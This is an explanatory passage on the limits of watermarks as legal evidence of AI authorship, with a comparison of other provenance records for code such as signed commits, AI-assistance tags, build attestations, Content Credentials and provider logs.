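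Their own experiment was small, and its short texts made detection especially hard. They used 30 prose texts per scheme, each only 50 tokens long, and the detectors found the watermark in 5 to 9 of the 30. Detection would improve with longer texts, so these rates don't apply to watermarks in general. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%, which would be a serious problem in court. A different threshold might reduce that rate, but the detector would then miss more watermarked texts.

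The objection about error rates does not depend on the experiment, because an expert witness cannot state the error rate of a company's detector if the company has not published it. Nemecek and colleagues add that the same company sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and handles disputes about its results. They call for independent audits and for a way to challenge results without relying on the company alone. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice takes a small step by allowing detectors to export a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the content. This record would show which text the detector examined and what it reported, but not whether the result was correct.

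Courts may first use watermarks to check filings by lawyers. Some US judges require lawyers to disclose any AI assistance, and Holland & Hart expects that a watermark could help audit compliance without serving as a test of authorship. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) advises forensic experts to treat a watermark as supporting evidence, not as decisive. Edwards expects some lawyers to cite removal tools to cast doubt on any watermark result, and others to argue that using such a tool is evidence of guilt.

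### Other records for code

Software projects already keep records that can answer some questions about origin better than a watermark. Most projects use Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a commit, with a message, a date and the author's name. Anyone can type a false name or date into an ordinary commit. A signed commit adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that someone with a particular private key approved those exact changes. The signature does not show who wrote them, because a developer can sign code from a chatbot, and an AI agent running on the developer's computer may be able to sign with the developer's key.

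An AI-assistance tag is a line in the commit message, such as `Assisted-by:` followed by the name of a tool. The developer or the tool declares it, so its value depends on their honesty. Unlike a watermark, it works even for a single-character change. A signature on the commit also covers the message, so removing the tag later invalidates the signature. However, the signature does not reveal whether the developer left out a tag in the first place.

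A build attestation is a statement signed by the system that builds a program. It records the source version and build process used, along with a hash of the resulting file. Compilation destroys most of the choices that carry a watermark, but an investigator can use the attestation to trace the compiled program back to its source. The attestation contains no evidence about who or what wrote that source.

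Content Credentials can record which software made or processed a file, but Schnell notes that a valid signature does not prove the recorded history is true or complete. A function copied from a chat window has no such record.

If a provider keeps logs, they can link a particular output to an account and a time, although several people may share the account. Logs are therefore the best of these records for showing that somebody used the model. They can also cover code with no entropy. But a match on a short, standard function means little, because the developer could easily have written the same thing. The provider may also delete the logs or refuse access without a court order, and there may be no provider if someone ran an open model on their own computer.

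| Record | What it is evidence of | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular company's model processed the text | Editing, refactoring or compiling the code; copying too short a piece |
| Signed commit | The holder of a key approved these changes | Combining or rewriting commits; copying code out of the repository |
| AI-assistance tag | Someone declared that a tool had helped | Leaving it out; rewriting the commit message |
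| Build attestation | A build system made this program from this source | Distributing the program without it; changing the program, so that the hash no longer matches |
| Content Credentials | The signer recorded how a file was made or processed | Re-saving, converting or copying the content |
| Provider log | An account received this output at a certain time | Deletion; use of a model that keeps no log |

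These records are most useful together. Suppose a company finds a security flaw in a program it has released and wants to know whether AI wrote the faulty function. The build attestation identifies the source version, and the signed commit identifies the key of the developer who approved the function. A tag may name the coding assistant, and the provider's log may contain the session. If the developer pasted the function from a chat window and left out the tag, the attestation and the signature would still be valid, but neither would show that AI was involved. The company would then have to rely on the provider's log, what the developer says, or whatever watermark remained in the function.
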